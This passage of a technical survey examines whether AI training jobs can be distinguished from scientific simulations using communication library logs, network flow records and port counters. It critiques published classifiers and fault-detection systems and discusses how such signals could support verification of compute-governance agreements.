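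The PARATEC figures only modestly support this expectation. VASP is the only other code in the collection with spectral methods as its main dwarf. Counting confusions with VASP as correct would raise PARATEC's recall from 63.1 to about 67 percent, and the classifier assigned 78 percent of the missed entries to programs other than the three the paper singles out. However, mistaking PARATEC for VASP would do no harm to someone looking for AI training, because both are simulations.

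The way the researchers divided the data is a bigger problem. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. They kept the mix of codes equal across the parts, but the paper does not mention keeping entries from the same run together. If they didn't, entries from the same run almost certainly ended up in both the training and test sets.

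In the reference simulation, 64 ranks each send messages of 10,485,760 bytes to six neighbors, which gives 384 almost identical entries. The researchers kept 5 percent of their data, which would leave about 19 of these entries, perhaps 15 for training and 4 for testing. The software could label the 4 correctly by matching their message size to the training entries. If the user changed the blocks from 512 cells wide to 500, the messages would be 10,000,000 bytes and matching by size might not work. The researchers grouped message sizes into ranges, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

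Their sampling may have made the overlap worse. To give each code an equal number of entries, they oversampled codes with little data, which usually means duplicating some entries. They did this before the split, so copies of one entry could have been in both the training and test sets.

The test may also understate accuracy, because it scores single entries and a center needs to identify whole jobs. Software could label every entry in a job and choose the most common label. That might identify PARATEC reliably even with 63 percent of the entries right, unless the errors were concentrated in particular runs. The 88.3 percent could therefore overestimate or underestimate accuracy on new jobs. The graph study avoids the overlap because it compares whole runs. Peisert's experiments also avoid it, and the methods there did badly in most cases when classifying single ranks.

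### What the 99.6 percent on Mira measures

*Characterize and Classify HPC Applications Using Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Kettimuthu and colleagues, 2019) reports the highest accuracy. Its classifier used combined scheduler, file and Autoperf logs from Argonne's Mira to identify the program in 99.6 percent of test jobs. A fuller account, *Characterization and Identification of HPC Applications at Leadership Computing Facility* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues), reports 99.5 percent for a similar classifier.

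The fuller account lists seven features:

- the share of run time spent in MPI
- the share of run time spent on file operations through MPI
- operations per second
- floating-point operations per second
- ranks per server
- memory reads per clock cycle
- memory writes per clock cycle

Only the first is about communication between ranks, and it doesn't include the operation, the partners or the message sizes. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about communication patterns, although the classifier used MPI logs.

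The classifier predicts the name of the executable file. Liu and colleagues used the 20 most common names from 2018, which covered 94.9 percent of 127,585 program runs, and labeled the rest "other". They trained on a random 70 percent of the runs and tested on the rest. Mira had 6 to 10 times as many program runs as jobs because one job can start a program repeatedly. Many test runs therefore probably had near-copies from the same job in the training set.

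The classifier may also have learned users' habits. In a plot of the runs by similarity, the clusters matched both user names and executable names fairly well, and some features, such as ranks per server, are partly the user's choice. The 99.6 percent therefore mainly measures how well the classifier can predict a run's executable name after seeing similar runs, often by the same people.

Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Log-Based Identification, Classification, and Behavior Prediction of HPC Applications*, replaced the seven features with 12 hardware counters, two of which count point-to-point network traffic. Accuracy was 99.1 percent, precision 96.7 percent and recall 96.3 percent. If precision and recall are averages over programs, their lower values suggest that the classifier did worse on rarer programs. The paper describes Mira's users and programs as highly repetitive, which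 makes a test on a random split even easier. For predicting run times, the researchers split the data by date, training on about the first ten months of a year and testing on the rest. That would have been a better test of program identification too.

### Programs that are not on the list

A classifier with a fixed list of programs assigns every run a name from that list, even if the program is not on it. Peisert's classifiers were trained on no runs of Hypre, a library for solving sparse systems of equations, and in the first experiment the four methods labelled it as GTC, MHD2D or SuperLU. A classifier trained only on scientific codes would likewise label a center's first AI training job as the scientific code it most resembled.

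*Taxonomist* (Ates, Tuncer and colleagues, 2018) added an "unknown" category. It has a separate classifier for each of 11 programs and labels a run "unknown" if no classifier's confidence reaches 75 percent. The classifiers used 721 measurements per second from each server of a small supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories, covering memory, processors and network cards but not MPI calls.

Every version of the software that Ates and colleagues built scored above 99 percent when the training data included every program and every input. They call this situation unrealistic, so they also removed one input at a time from the training data, and then one program at a time. The software usually recognized a known program with a new input and usually labelled a missing program "unknown". It did worst on BT and SP, two benchmark solvers that behave alike and that it tended to confuse.

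They also tried cryptocurrency miners, password crackers and 58,366 ordinary jobs from 28 users, and the best versions labelled nearly all of them "unknown". Software that always answered "unknown" would also pass this test, so the result is informative only together with the others. The "unknown" label is also of limited use in a search for AI training, because an unfamiliar training program and an unfamiliar simulation would both receive it.

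Jakobsche and Ciorba instead classify the program file itself. They compare executables by fuzzy hashes, short codes that stay similar when files are similar, and their classifier covers 92 classes and can also label a program "unknown". This approach is less promising for AI training, where the executable is often just the Python interpreter and the user's code is in a separate script. *SIREN* (2025) reports that operators generally know little about a job beyond its name and the name of its executable, which suggests that classifiers based on MPI records have not become routine.

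### Deep learning jobs

The Berkeley collections date from 2012 or earlier, before neural network training became a large part of the work on shared machines, and neither includes a training job. *Cross-System Analysis of Job Characterization and Scheduling in Large-Scale Computing Clusters* (Zhang, Soundar Raj and colleagues, 2024) finds that the growing use of these machines for deep learning is changing their workloads. A classifier trained on the older logs would be out of date even for some simulations, because many have since moved to GPUs.

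Newer research on GPU machines can use data other than records of MPI or NCCL calls. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025), for example, relies on hardware counters inside the GPUs of the Perlmutter supercomputer. *Tools-CC-Bench* describes the communication patterns of scientific and AI workloads as markedly different, but it does not test whether those patterns can distinguish unlabelled jobs.

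No published classifier appears to have been trained on communication library records from both simulations and AI training. Separating these two groups should be easier than identifying which of 29 codes is running, since most training jobs have large, repeated collectives and most simulations don't. But a classifier could have a high average score and still fail on the few simulations that resemble training. The 29 codes don't include a molecular Hartree-Fock program like GAMESS, whose large matrix sums are among the closest matches to gradient traffic.

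A convincing test would need records from both MPI and NCCL, since an MPI log alone would omit most AI training traffic. It would also need to include programs, both AI and scientific, that were entirely excluded from the classifier's training data. The mixed traces that Shen and colleagues released are a possible starting point. Adding Hartree-Fock codes, eigenvalue solvers that use NCCL and neural networks that exchange halos would test the classifier on cases where the two kinds of traffic overlap.

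## Recognizing training jobs from network flow records

Cloud companies rent GPUs to customers whose code they usually can't inspect. If a customer's training job slows down, the company knows which servers the job runs on but not how the customer split the model, so it can't tell which GPUs should be exchanging data. To find faults, several companies have built software that works this out from the network traffic. This software is the nearest thing so far to recognizing training from network data alone.

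The inference is possible because the training settings and GPU placement determine the communication matrix. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* shows this with a 39-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, where two ways of splitting the model produced different matrices. An operator can also infer the settings from the matrix if the job is a training job.

### How LLMPrism rebuilds a job

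LLMPrism, a system by Jiang and colleagues, has run since October 2024 on a large production platform for training language models. Its only input is flow records made from packets that the switches copy.

To find the jobs, LLMPrism first puts any two GPUs that exchange a flow in the same cluster. This step alone would split most jobs into several clusters, because traffic inside a server never reaches a switch. Suppose that in the reference training job each GPU sends data over the network only to the GPU at the same position in the next server. The flow records then contain eight separate rings of eight GPUs. All eight rings occupy the same eight servers, so LLMPrism merges them into one job with 64 GPUs. The merge works only if each server belongs to one job. If two customers each rented half the GPUs in the same servers, LLMPrism would merge their jobs into one.

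Next, LLMPrism looks for gaps between flows to find where each training step ends. This is easy in the reference training job, because the 2.2-second pause in gradient traffic is about 275 times longer than the usual 8 milliseconds between all-reduces. Pipeline traffic is harder to divide into steps. In the 32-GPU job described earlier, a server in the middle of the pipeline sends data every 54 milliseconds, and the pause at the end of a step lasts perhaps 0.2 seconds, less than four times as long. A short delay from congestion could look like the end of a step.

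LLMPrism then labels each pair of GPUs as pipeline if all the flows between them in a step have the same size, and as data-parallel otherwise. Each pipeline transfer carries the activations of one micro-batch, and the micro-batches in a job are normally all the same size. Data-parallel transfers carry gradients in buckets that end where a layer's weights end, so their sizes vary.

LLMPrism corrects wrong labels by checking which GPUs are connected. If four GPUs pass gradients around a ring and one of the four links is labeled as pipeline, the other three links still connect the GPUs at its ends, so the label must be wrong. This check can't correct a wrong label in a group of two GPUs, which has only one link. The opposite error, labeling a pipeline link as data-parallel, would join two groups that should be separate.

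Finally, LLMPrism uses the labels and times to rebuild a timeline for each GPU, so an engineer can find the GPU that is slowing down the others. For a pipeline job, the timeline should also show how many micro-batches there are, because each GPU has one block of communication per micro-batch in the forward pass and one in the backward pass.

LLMPrism used one minute of flow records to find 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it labeled 96.00 percent of the pairs correctly before the correction and 100 percent after it. The timelines were accurate to within 0.3 percent, which would be about 20 milliseconds for the reference job's 6.6-second step.

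The perfect score is limited evidence of the method's accuracy, because all the pairs come from five jobs of the same size on one platform, and pairs within a job repeat the same few patterns. The size rule could also fail on some ordinary training jobs. One of the language models that Li and colleagues recorded summed its whole gradient in one message. A program that does this might produce equal-sized flows on every link of the ring. The rule would then label every pair as pipeline, leaving no correct data-parallel labels to use in repairing the others. It would probably label expert traffic as data-parallel, since the amounts depend on the input.

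### A simulation put through the same steps

Every job on the platform trains a model, so the results show that LLMPrism can separate training jobs from one another, but not whether it can separate training from simulation. The following discussion applies the same steps by hand to the reference simulation. It is reasoning about that example, not a result that Jiang and colleagues report.

The simulation has 4 by 4 by 4 blocks, with eight ranks per server in numerical order. All exchanges along x and half of those along y stay inside servers. The remaining traffic joins the GPUs into eight clusters of eight, each with one GPU in every server. The clusters and the merged job are therefore the same size as in the training job.

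| Stage | Reference training job | Reference simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of GPUs that exchange flows | 8 clusters of 8 | 8 clusters of 8 |
| After merging clusters on the same servers | one job, 64 GPUs | one job, 64 GPUs |
| Pairs with traffic between servers | 64 | 96 |
| Length of a step | 6.6 s | 5 ms |
| Flow sizes within one pair | several | one, 10.5 MB |
| Label | data-parallel | pipeline |

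The gap detector would also work if the flow records were precise to a fraction of a millisecond. With a 400-gigabit network card for each GPU, the three faces that leave the server take about 0.6 milliseconds to send, and then nothing is sent for more than 4 milliseconds if the program doesn't overlap sending with computation. LLMPrism would report the simulation as a training job that uses only pipeline parallelism and completes 200 steps a second.

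An engineer would find that report odd, because a pipeline stage exchanges data only with the stages before and after it, while here each GPU has three partners on other servers. LLMPrism does not need to check for this because its platform hosts no simulations. Such a check would detect the simulation divided into blocks but not the one divided into slabs, where no rank has more than two partners.

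With slabs, only the first and last ranks on each server exchange data over the network, so the flow records would contain eight separate pairs of GPUs and nothing from the other 48. No two pairs span the same two servers, so if the merge requires identical sets of servers, LLMPrism would report eight two-GPU jobs instead of one.

The pipeline label is also fragile. The reference simulation runs an 8-byte all-reduce at every step, and some of the all-reduce messages may pass between ranks that also exchange faces. Those pairs would then have two flow sizes and get a data-parallel label, unless the operator ignored very small flows. A multigrid solver such as AMG2023 often sends messages of very different sizes to the same neighbor, so its pairs could easily look data-parallel too. For a job of unknown type, the labels show only whether a pair's message sizes are constant or vary.

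### Working from one reading per second

An operator can infer a job's structure from even coarser data. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Alibaba Cloud that monitors more than 40,000 GPUs. The operator can't record individual connections without changing software inside customers' containers, which it rules out for privacy, security and stability reasons. The system instead uses each network card's throughput, read once a second.

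A training step on this cloud typically lasts about 30 seconds, so one reading per second is enough to show a burst of gradient traffic in each step. SkeletonHunter applies a Fourier transform to short stretches of each card's readings to measure the strength of different cycles in its traffic over time, then groups cards with similar results. Cards that do the same work in different copies of the model should have the same cycles, so the number of cards in a group should equal the number of copies. Dividing the job's total number of cards by the number of copies gives the number of GPUs per copy. The order in which bursts begin gives the order of the pipeline stages.

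The groups should be as equal in size as possible, their average size, rounded to a whole number, must divide the total number of cards, and no group may include two cards from the same server. These conditions build in assumptions about how customers lay out training jobs. The grouping probably relies heavily on them, because all the GPUs in one pipeline stage are busy at the same times, so their traffic alone may not be enough to assign them to the right groups.

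The reference jobs illustrate how much depends on the conditions, though this too is reasoning, not a reported test. In the training job, all 64 cards have the same cycle, and the correct answer is one group of 64, since every GPU has a full copy of the model. But a group can include only one card from each server, so the largest possible group has eight. SkeletonHunter could therefore conclude that there are eight copies, each split over eight GPUs. In the simulation, all 64 cards have an almost constant rate at one reading per second, so they also look alike, and SkeletonHunter could reach the same conclusion, mistaking the simulation for an ordinary training job.

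Such errors matter less for SkeletonHunter's own purpose, deciding which connections to test for faults. In a 512-GPU job, each GPU has 64 possible destinations if it communicates only with GPUs at the same position in other servers. It uses only nine, so knowing the job's structure removes 86 percent of the tests.

Over six months, SkeletonHunter found 4,816 network failures with 98.2 percent precision and 99.3 percent recall. These figures don't measure how often it infers a job's structure correctly. However, the high recall is some indirect evidence that the inferred connections are mostly right, because a badly wrong structure would presumably have left many faulty connections untested.

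SkeletonHunter's design also suggests that traffic between cards at different positions in their servers could help identify simulations. Communication libraries such as NCCL are designed to avoid this traffic by first moving the data over NVLink to the GPU at the matching position, then sending it across the network. In the reference simulation, a third of the traffic between servers runs between GPUs at different positions, and an MPI program may well send it directly. Heavy direct traffic between different positions would be evidence against NCCL training, although a simulation could avoid it by arranging its blocks differently.

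### Repetition and the number of flows

*FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fault detector that relies on the regularity of gradient traffic. In many new networks, switches spread the packets of each transfer over all available paths. If a server sends d bytes to another through s upper-level switches, of which f are unavailable, each remaining path carries d/(s − f) bytes. The reference training job's 27.6 GB would arrive as 1.7 GB from each of 16 switches at every step. The detector treats any departure from this repetition, called temporal symmetry, as a sign of a fault. In a simulated network with 32 lower-level switches, it detected a single link that corrupted 1.5 percent of its packets.

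FlowPulse uses a modified NCCL that marks the packets of one all-reduce per step with the step's number, so the switches can detect exactly when a new step begins. This avoids the errors of gap detection but requires changes to the customer's software. Krebs and colleagues also compare total volume instead of peak speed, because the total changes less when some GPUs start late. An observer could do the same to match one step with the next. But a simulation with a fixed grid also sends the same amount through each port at every step, so repetition isn't evidence that a job is training.

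The number of flows that leave a rack may be more useful. According to *MonkeyTree*, a ring sends one flow out of each rack it spans, however many of its GPUs are there. If each reference job filled two racks of four servers, the training job's eight rings would send eight flows out of each rack. The simulation would send 32, because each of the 32 GPUs in a rack has one neighbor in the other rack. A simulation divided into slabs would again be the exception, with only two flows. A job that fits in one rack sends nothing past the rack's switch, so an observer who collected flows only higher in the network would miss it.

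Companies that control the training software have less need to infer anything from flows. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at ByteDance that modifies NCCL to record each operation's name, sequence number and size, and the progress of its data through each connection. The system detected problems within 15 seconds in 90 percent of cases. Library records don't necessarily mark the training steps, though. The paper notes that another system, GREYHOUND, records the times of collective operations and then has to use rules of thumb to divide them into steps.

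### The missing test on mixed jobs

No published study appears to have tested these systems, or any other classifier of flow records, on a mix of training jobs and scientific simulations. The accuracy figures for flow-based systems all come from platforms or experiments where every job was training, so they can't be used to estimate how often such a system would mistake a simulation for training.

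The closest tests use measurements of the GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe to measure electric current while GPUs ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and other computation with 97 percent accuracy on models not in its training data. The weight update made training especially easy to recognize. Flow records don't capture this update directly because it happens locally, and it may appear only as a short pause in traffic after the gradient sum.

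*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from the GPUs' built-in monitoring. Its data cover 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised as something else), 40 inference workloads, and 19 workloads that don't involve machine learning. Flow-based research lacks this kind of mixture, but the non-ML sample is small. Even if a classifier got all 19 right, its true error rate on such workloads could be as high as about 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

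A test of flow records should also include inference jobs. A model split across GPUs needs pipeline and tensor traffic for both training and inference, but only training needs the gradient sum. A classifier that relied on pipeline traffic could therefore confuse training, inference and simulation. Knowing the number format would not solve this. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), low-precision formats may be more common in AI than in other computing, but they are unlikely to separate training from inference reliably.

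Some of the data for a mixed test already exist. Zhejiang Lab publishes traces of language-model training on its clusters, including network traffic, under a license that allows reuse. Pairing them with simulation records from another center would be risky, because a classifier could learn to recognize the machines by their card speeds or numbers of GPUs per server. Running both kinds of job on the same cluster would be better. A cheaper option is to take the library traces that Shen and colleagues released and replay them in a network simulator, which would produce flow records for both kinds of job on identical simulated hardware.

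Any such test should include a simple rule for comparison, such as one based on the number of bytes a server sends between two pauses. This rule would easily separate the reference training job, which sends 27.6 GB, from the reference simulation, which sends about 250 MB. But it would fail on the turbulence simulation of Yeung and colleagues. If each transpose counts as one burst, a server there sends about 30 GB to other servers per burst, almost the same as the training job.

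## Combining the evidence, and what it could show under an AI agreement

A rule based on one feature, such as the bytes sent between two pauses, fails on some jobs. An observer who combines several features can classify many of those jobs correctly. The table lists five features, with the most useful first. A "large reduction" here means an all-reduce or reduce-scatter on a buffer of at least 1 MB.

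| Feature | Typical of training | Typical of simulation | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes per step in large reductions | gigabytes | none | Hartree-Fock codes and some eigenvalue solvers sum large matrices |
| Servers each server sends to | one or two | two or three for halos, many for transposes | slab simulations have two, expert training can have several |
| Message sizes | a few fixed sizes, mostly in collectives | fixed point-to-point sizes and tiny all-reduces | pipeline stages also send fixed point-to-point sizes |
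| Length and steadiness of the cycle | seconds, with a pause in gradient traffic | milliseconds | turbulence codes take seconds, small models take many steps a second |
| Change over the run | none for thousands of steps | none, except in programs such as LU solvers | expert traffic shifts as the gate learns |

The first feature deserves the most weight because anyone who trains several copies of a model has to combine the copies' gradients, however they split the rest of the work. If a library log records the number format, that format can rule out many of the exceptions, which normally use 8-byte numbers. The 1 MB cutoff misses very small models, such as the mesh network on Frontier, whose gradient is 0.37 MB.

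### Four jobs compared

The next table applies these features to the two reference jobs, the turbulence simulation of Yeung and colleagues, and an invented training job that combines pipeline and expert parallelism. The invented job, called the expert job below, also runs on 64 GPUs in eight servers. It has four pipeline stages of two servers each. Each of the model's 32 layers has 16 experts, one on each GPU in its stage, and each token goes to two of them. The experts together have 40 billion parameters, and the shared layers have 2 billion. Each token uses 7 billion of these parameters, so a step takes as much arithmetic as in the reference training job. The job processes 4 million tokens per step, in micro-batches of 4,096 tokens per GPU. The model's width is 4,096, and each number takes 2 bytes.

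Each GPU then handles 250,000 tokens per step and sends 8,192 bytes per token to each of two experts. One sixteenth of that data stays on the same GPU, so 3.84 GB leaves the GPU in each round of all-to-alls. Eight layers with four rounds each bring the total to 123 GB, and pipeline traffic adds about 3 GB.

| | Reference training job | Reference simulation | Turbulence simulation | Expert job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
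| Large reductions, sent per GPU per step | 27.6 GB | none | none | 1.9 GB |
| Other traffic, sent per GPU per step | almost none | 63 MB | 93 GB | 126 GB |
| Servers each server sends to | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| Main sizes in a library log | 25 MB | 10.5 MB and 8 bytes | 4.3 GB | 67, 34 and 25 MB |
| Length of a step | 6.6 s | 5 ms | 10.7 s | about 7 s |
| Change over the run | none | none | none in size, some in timing | amounts between pairs shift |
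| Is a library log enough? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Are flow records enough? | probably | yes | partly | no |
| Are port counters enough? | no | no | no | no |

A library log is enough to classify all four jobs if it covers every GPU, every call and several steps. The expert job is the hardest because large reductions make up only 1.5 percent of the bytes it sends, so a rule based on their share of traffic would miss it. A rule based on their absolute size would still distinguish it from both simulations, which have no large reductions.

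With flow records, the reference simulation is easy to recognize from its three partners and its 5-millisecond cycle. The reference training job is also fairly easy to recognize, but a Hartree-Fock code that summed an equally large matrix would produce the same flows. The turbulence simulation's seven equal partners rule out plain data parallelism but not expert parallelism. In the expert-parallel job, each server sends about 550 GB per step to other servers, and only 1.9 GB of that is the gradient sum. Comparing successive steps could still distinguish this job from the turbulence simulation, unless the training software pads its messages.

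Port counters alone are not enough to identify any of the jobs. At one reading per second, only the reference training job has an obvious cycle, and a simulation that regularly stops to write results could produce the same cycle. The other three jobs send nearly constant traffic to other servers, at roughly 50, 40 and 80 GB/s per server. The figure for the turbulence simulation counts only 53 of the 93 GB that each GPU sends per step, because the other 40 GB goes to GPUs in the same server.

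### Estimating a model's size

Once an observer knows that a job is training, the job's traffic can also indicate the size of the model, which could matter under an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a model's parameter count among the claims that countries might want to verify, and limits on model size among the rules they might agree on.

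The estimate comes from running the volume formula backwards. Suppose the observer measures 27.6 GB per GPU per step on 64 GPUs. The answer depends on how the training software works:

| Assumed method | Bytes sent per parameter | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce, 2-byte gradients | 3.94 | 7.0 billion |
| Ring all-reduce, 4-byte gradients | 7.88 | 3.5 billion |
| Fully sharded, 2-byte weights and gradients | 5.91 | 4.7 billion |
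| Fully sharded, 2-byte weights and 4-byte gradients | 7.88 | 3.5 billion |
| Sum computed in the switches, 2-byte gradients | 2 | 13.8 billion |

The last row assumes the observer took the reading at a server's ports, where a ring would also send 27.6 GB. The estimates differ by a factor of four. If an agreement capped models at 5 billion parameters, this measurement alone could not show whether the job broke the rule.

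A library log would remove most of the uncertainty, because it records the operation, the buffer size and often the number format. Errors in the byte count matter much less. Avesani and colleagues put the protocol overhead of large training messages between servers at a few percent under favorable conditions, although retransmissions and other details of the network can add to it. An overhead of 3 percent would raise an estimate of 7 billion parameters to 7.2 billion.

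How the user splits the model can cause a far larger error in estimating its size. In the expert job, the gradient sum implies 0.5 billion parameters per GPU. An observer who recognized the four pipeline stages would multiply by four and get 2 billion, the size of the shared layers. The whole model has 42 billion, but the other 40 billion belong to experts whose gradients never cross the network. Jia and colleagues likewise found that model size affects their NCCL logs only indirectly, through how engineers split the model and the resulting message sizes.

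Regulators have usually set thresholds in operations instead of parameters, and traffic is less important for those thresholds. Heim and colleagues propose compute accounting, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed, their utilization and the time a customer had them. They calculate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 60,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. The reference training job, with its 64 GPUs, would need about 124 years to perform that many operations. Traffic adds evidence of which servers worked together, so that a company can tell one large job from many small ones.

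### Traffic from models in use

An agreement might restrict training but allow inference, including serving, in which a finished model answers users' requests. Serving a large model takes several GPUs, so it produces some of the same traffic as training.

Under tensor parallelism, the GPUs run all-reduces in every layer for every token they generate. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) found that this communication can take 30 to 40 percent of the time needed to generate text. Suppose a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 serves 64 users at once. Each all-reduce handles 524 KB, and the GPUs run 64 of them in each step, which generates one token for every user. When the model reads a prompt of 4,096 tokens, each all-reduce handles 34 MB, as it would for a training micro-batch of the same length, so a search for large all-reduces would flag this inference job.

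Mixture-of-experts models also need all-to-alls during inference, because tokens still have to reach their experts. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) puts these at a few megabytes per operation and describes inference messages generally as small to medium. In training, it finds that the data-parallel and sharded collectives carry the largest volumes.

Serving has no counterpart to those data-parallel collectives. To serve more users, a company starts more copies of the model, and the copies don't need to communicate with one another. The makeup of each group of GPUs can help an analyst distinguish a gradient sum from tensor traffic. In the training log that Jia and colleagues studied, tensor traffic ran in groups of eight GPUs on one server, while the main data-parallel traffic ran in groups of 32 GPUs on 32 different servers.

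If a complete log contains no gradient reductions, the job was not ordinary data-parallel training during that period. It could still have been inference, a simulation, the training of a single copy of a model, or training in which the copies synchronize only rarely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, cites an experiment in which copies of a small language model trained for 500 steps between exchanges and performed about as well as with standard training. At the reference job's pace, 500 steps take 55 minutes, so an observer would need hours of records to draw a conclusion from the missing traffic.

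In pipeline inference, activations move only forward through the stages, and the only data sent back is the finished tokens, which are very small. Heavy traffic in both directions between two stages is therefore evidence against inference, though not against a simulation.

The distinction could become less useful if training changes. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers might come to spend most of their computing power on generating data for a model to learn from. Most of the traffic from such a project would look like inference, because generating that data is inference.

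### When few jobs are training

When training runs are rare, most of the jobs a classifier flags can be false alarms, even if it classifies almost every job correctly. Suppose a computing center runs 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are large training runs. The classifier detects 99 percent of the training runs and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,980 jobs. On average, it flags 19.8 training runs and 199.6 other jobs, so only about 9 percent of the flagged jobs are training runs.

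In general, with J jobs, T training runs, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

share of flagged jobs that are training = dT / (dT + f(J − T)).

| Jobs screened | Training runs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged jobs that are training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 99% | 2% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 95% | 5% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 99% | 0.1% | 66% |
| 200 | 20 | 99% | 2% | 85% |

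Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice, because of what could follow when a company wrongly reports a customer to a regulator. The second row of the table supports their warning.

The easiest remedy, shown in the last row, is to filter jobs by GPU count and duration before looking at any traffic. If only 200 of the jobs use enough GPUs for long enough to train a large model, the center can ignore the other 9,800. Heim and colleagues recommend such a filter, and companies can apply it with their billing records.

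Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would also help, but researchers would struggle to show it. If a classifier raises no false alarms on n jobs that are not AI training, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate of 0.1 percent would therefore take around 3,000 such jobs without a false alarm, and the jobs would have to resemble the center's own mix of programs.

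Adding a second traffic test helps less than it would if the two tests made their mistakes independently, because a Hartree-Fock code that resembles training in flow records also resembles it in port counters. If the mistakes were independent and each test had a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, both tests would flag only about four of the 9,980 other jobs, and 83 percent of the jobs flagged twice would be training. A test of something other than traffic, such as power use or the user's own declaration, is more likely to make different mistakes.

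### What governance researchers propose

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies classify their customers' workloads. The companies already collect billing data and measurements such as power use and the network bandwidth between servers. In six interviews, companies told the researchers that they often use such data to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Under the proposal, a company would first list the hardware it offers that could train an advanced model, then collect labelled examples of jobs on that hardware and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers who wanted this hardware would have to prove their identity and declare what they planned to run. The company would compare each declaration with its own classification of the job and investigate unclear cases.

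Checking a company's claim about its computing is a more realistic use of network data than classifying unknown jobs, because there is a specific claim to test. Some claims are doubtful even before anyone measures the traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that says it spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. Traffic could help test that claim, since a conventional weather simulation should have no multi-gigabyte reductions. But if the company said it was training a weather model, the traffic could not show whether the model was trained on weather maps or text.

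Regulators would also have to trust the measurements. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest taking them from the AI chips or from network switches, with security features in the hardware to prove where each report came from. They include communication patterns among the signs of large-scale training. But a switch only has information about the devices connected to it, so someone would have to combine reports from many switches to see a whole job. An operator could also leave some equipment out. O'Gara and colleagues do not settle which indicators work best or how well they would resist manipulation.

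Scher and Thiergart consider a harder case, in which one country checks another. They rate how feasible various indicators would be and estimate how long each would take to design and put in place:

| Indicator | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips | High | under 2 years |
| Power, traffic and other measurements compared with an inspected baseline | High | under 2 years |
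| Communication pattern within servers | Medium | under 1 year |
| Chip utilization | Medium | under 1 year |
| Power draw | Medium | under 1 year |
| Changes to weights in memory | Medium | under 3 years |
| Number of chips in a job | Low | under 1 year |
| Number format | Low | under 1 year |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. For all the ratings, Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The ratings are their judgments and include no measured error rates.

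The low rating for the number of chips conflicts with the filter Heim and colleagues recommend, but the two proposals are for different situations. A cloud company has many customers, and few of them rent thousands of GPUs. A government that controls a whole data center could divide one large job among many apparent users. The filter that raised the share of correct flags from 9 to 85 percent may therefore work for a cloud company but fail under an agreement between states.

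*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates workload classification as deployable now if the operator cooperates. It rates a version that could withstand deliberate evasion as "near-term", meaning that this version needs engineering but no fundamental research. That seems optimistic, because Ansari also notes that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against such evasion. The published accuracies for classifiers based on communication records or network traffic were measured on jobs that users had no reason to disguise.

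Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training as inference and recorded 680 power traces, though all came from single GPUs. No comparable test exists for the network traffic of a large job.

Scher and Thiergart's inspected baseline avoids part of this problem. An inspector reads the operator's code once, records measurements while the approved program runs, and needs to return only if the measurements change. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) builds detectors for both approaches. One learns from labelled examples of training, while another is given no examples of training, disguised work or non-AI programs before the test. The detectors use electric current, but the same design could use network traffic. It would work well for a steady simulation or training job, because the message sizes and partners stay the same for the whole run, but less well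 for inference, where traffic depends on how many users are active.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap all traffic into and out of a data center. For each piece of data, the device would store the time and a hash, a short code that changes if the data change. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. An inspector would not need to classify the traffic by looking for all-reduces, most of which would never reach the device anyway because they stay inside the data center.

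The bandwidth limits at the top of Scher and Thiergart's table are meant to make large-scale training impractical, not to detect it. Chips would work in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. With Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the example, each group would have to send 131 GB/s of gradients during training, but would need only about 85 KB/s for incoming tokens when the model is in use, which is 1.5 million times less. Scher and Thiergart assume that better training methods could reduce the gradient traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB/s, and suggest a limit of 125 KB/s. Even with that reduction, training would take about 100 times longer than without the limit. Loading the model through such a link would take about 75 days, so the operator would need occasional periods of full speed.

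Such a limit would suit a data center that only serves text models, but it would not work for a scientific computing center because it would also stop large simulations. At 125 KB/s, a single 10.5 MB face from the reference simulation would take 84 seconds to reach a neighboring group, while the simulation normally completes a step every 5 milliseconds. Centers that run simulations would still need some way to distinguish them from AI training.
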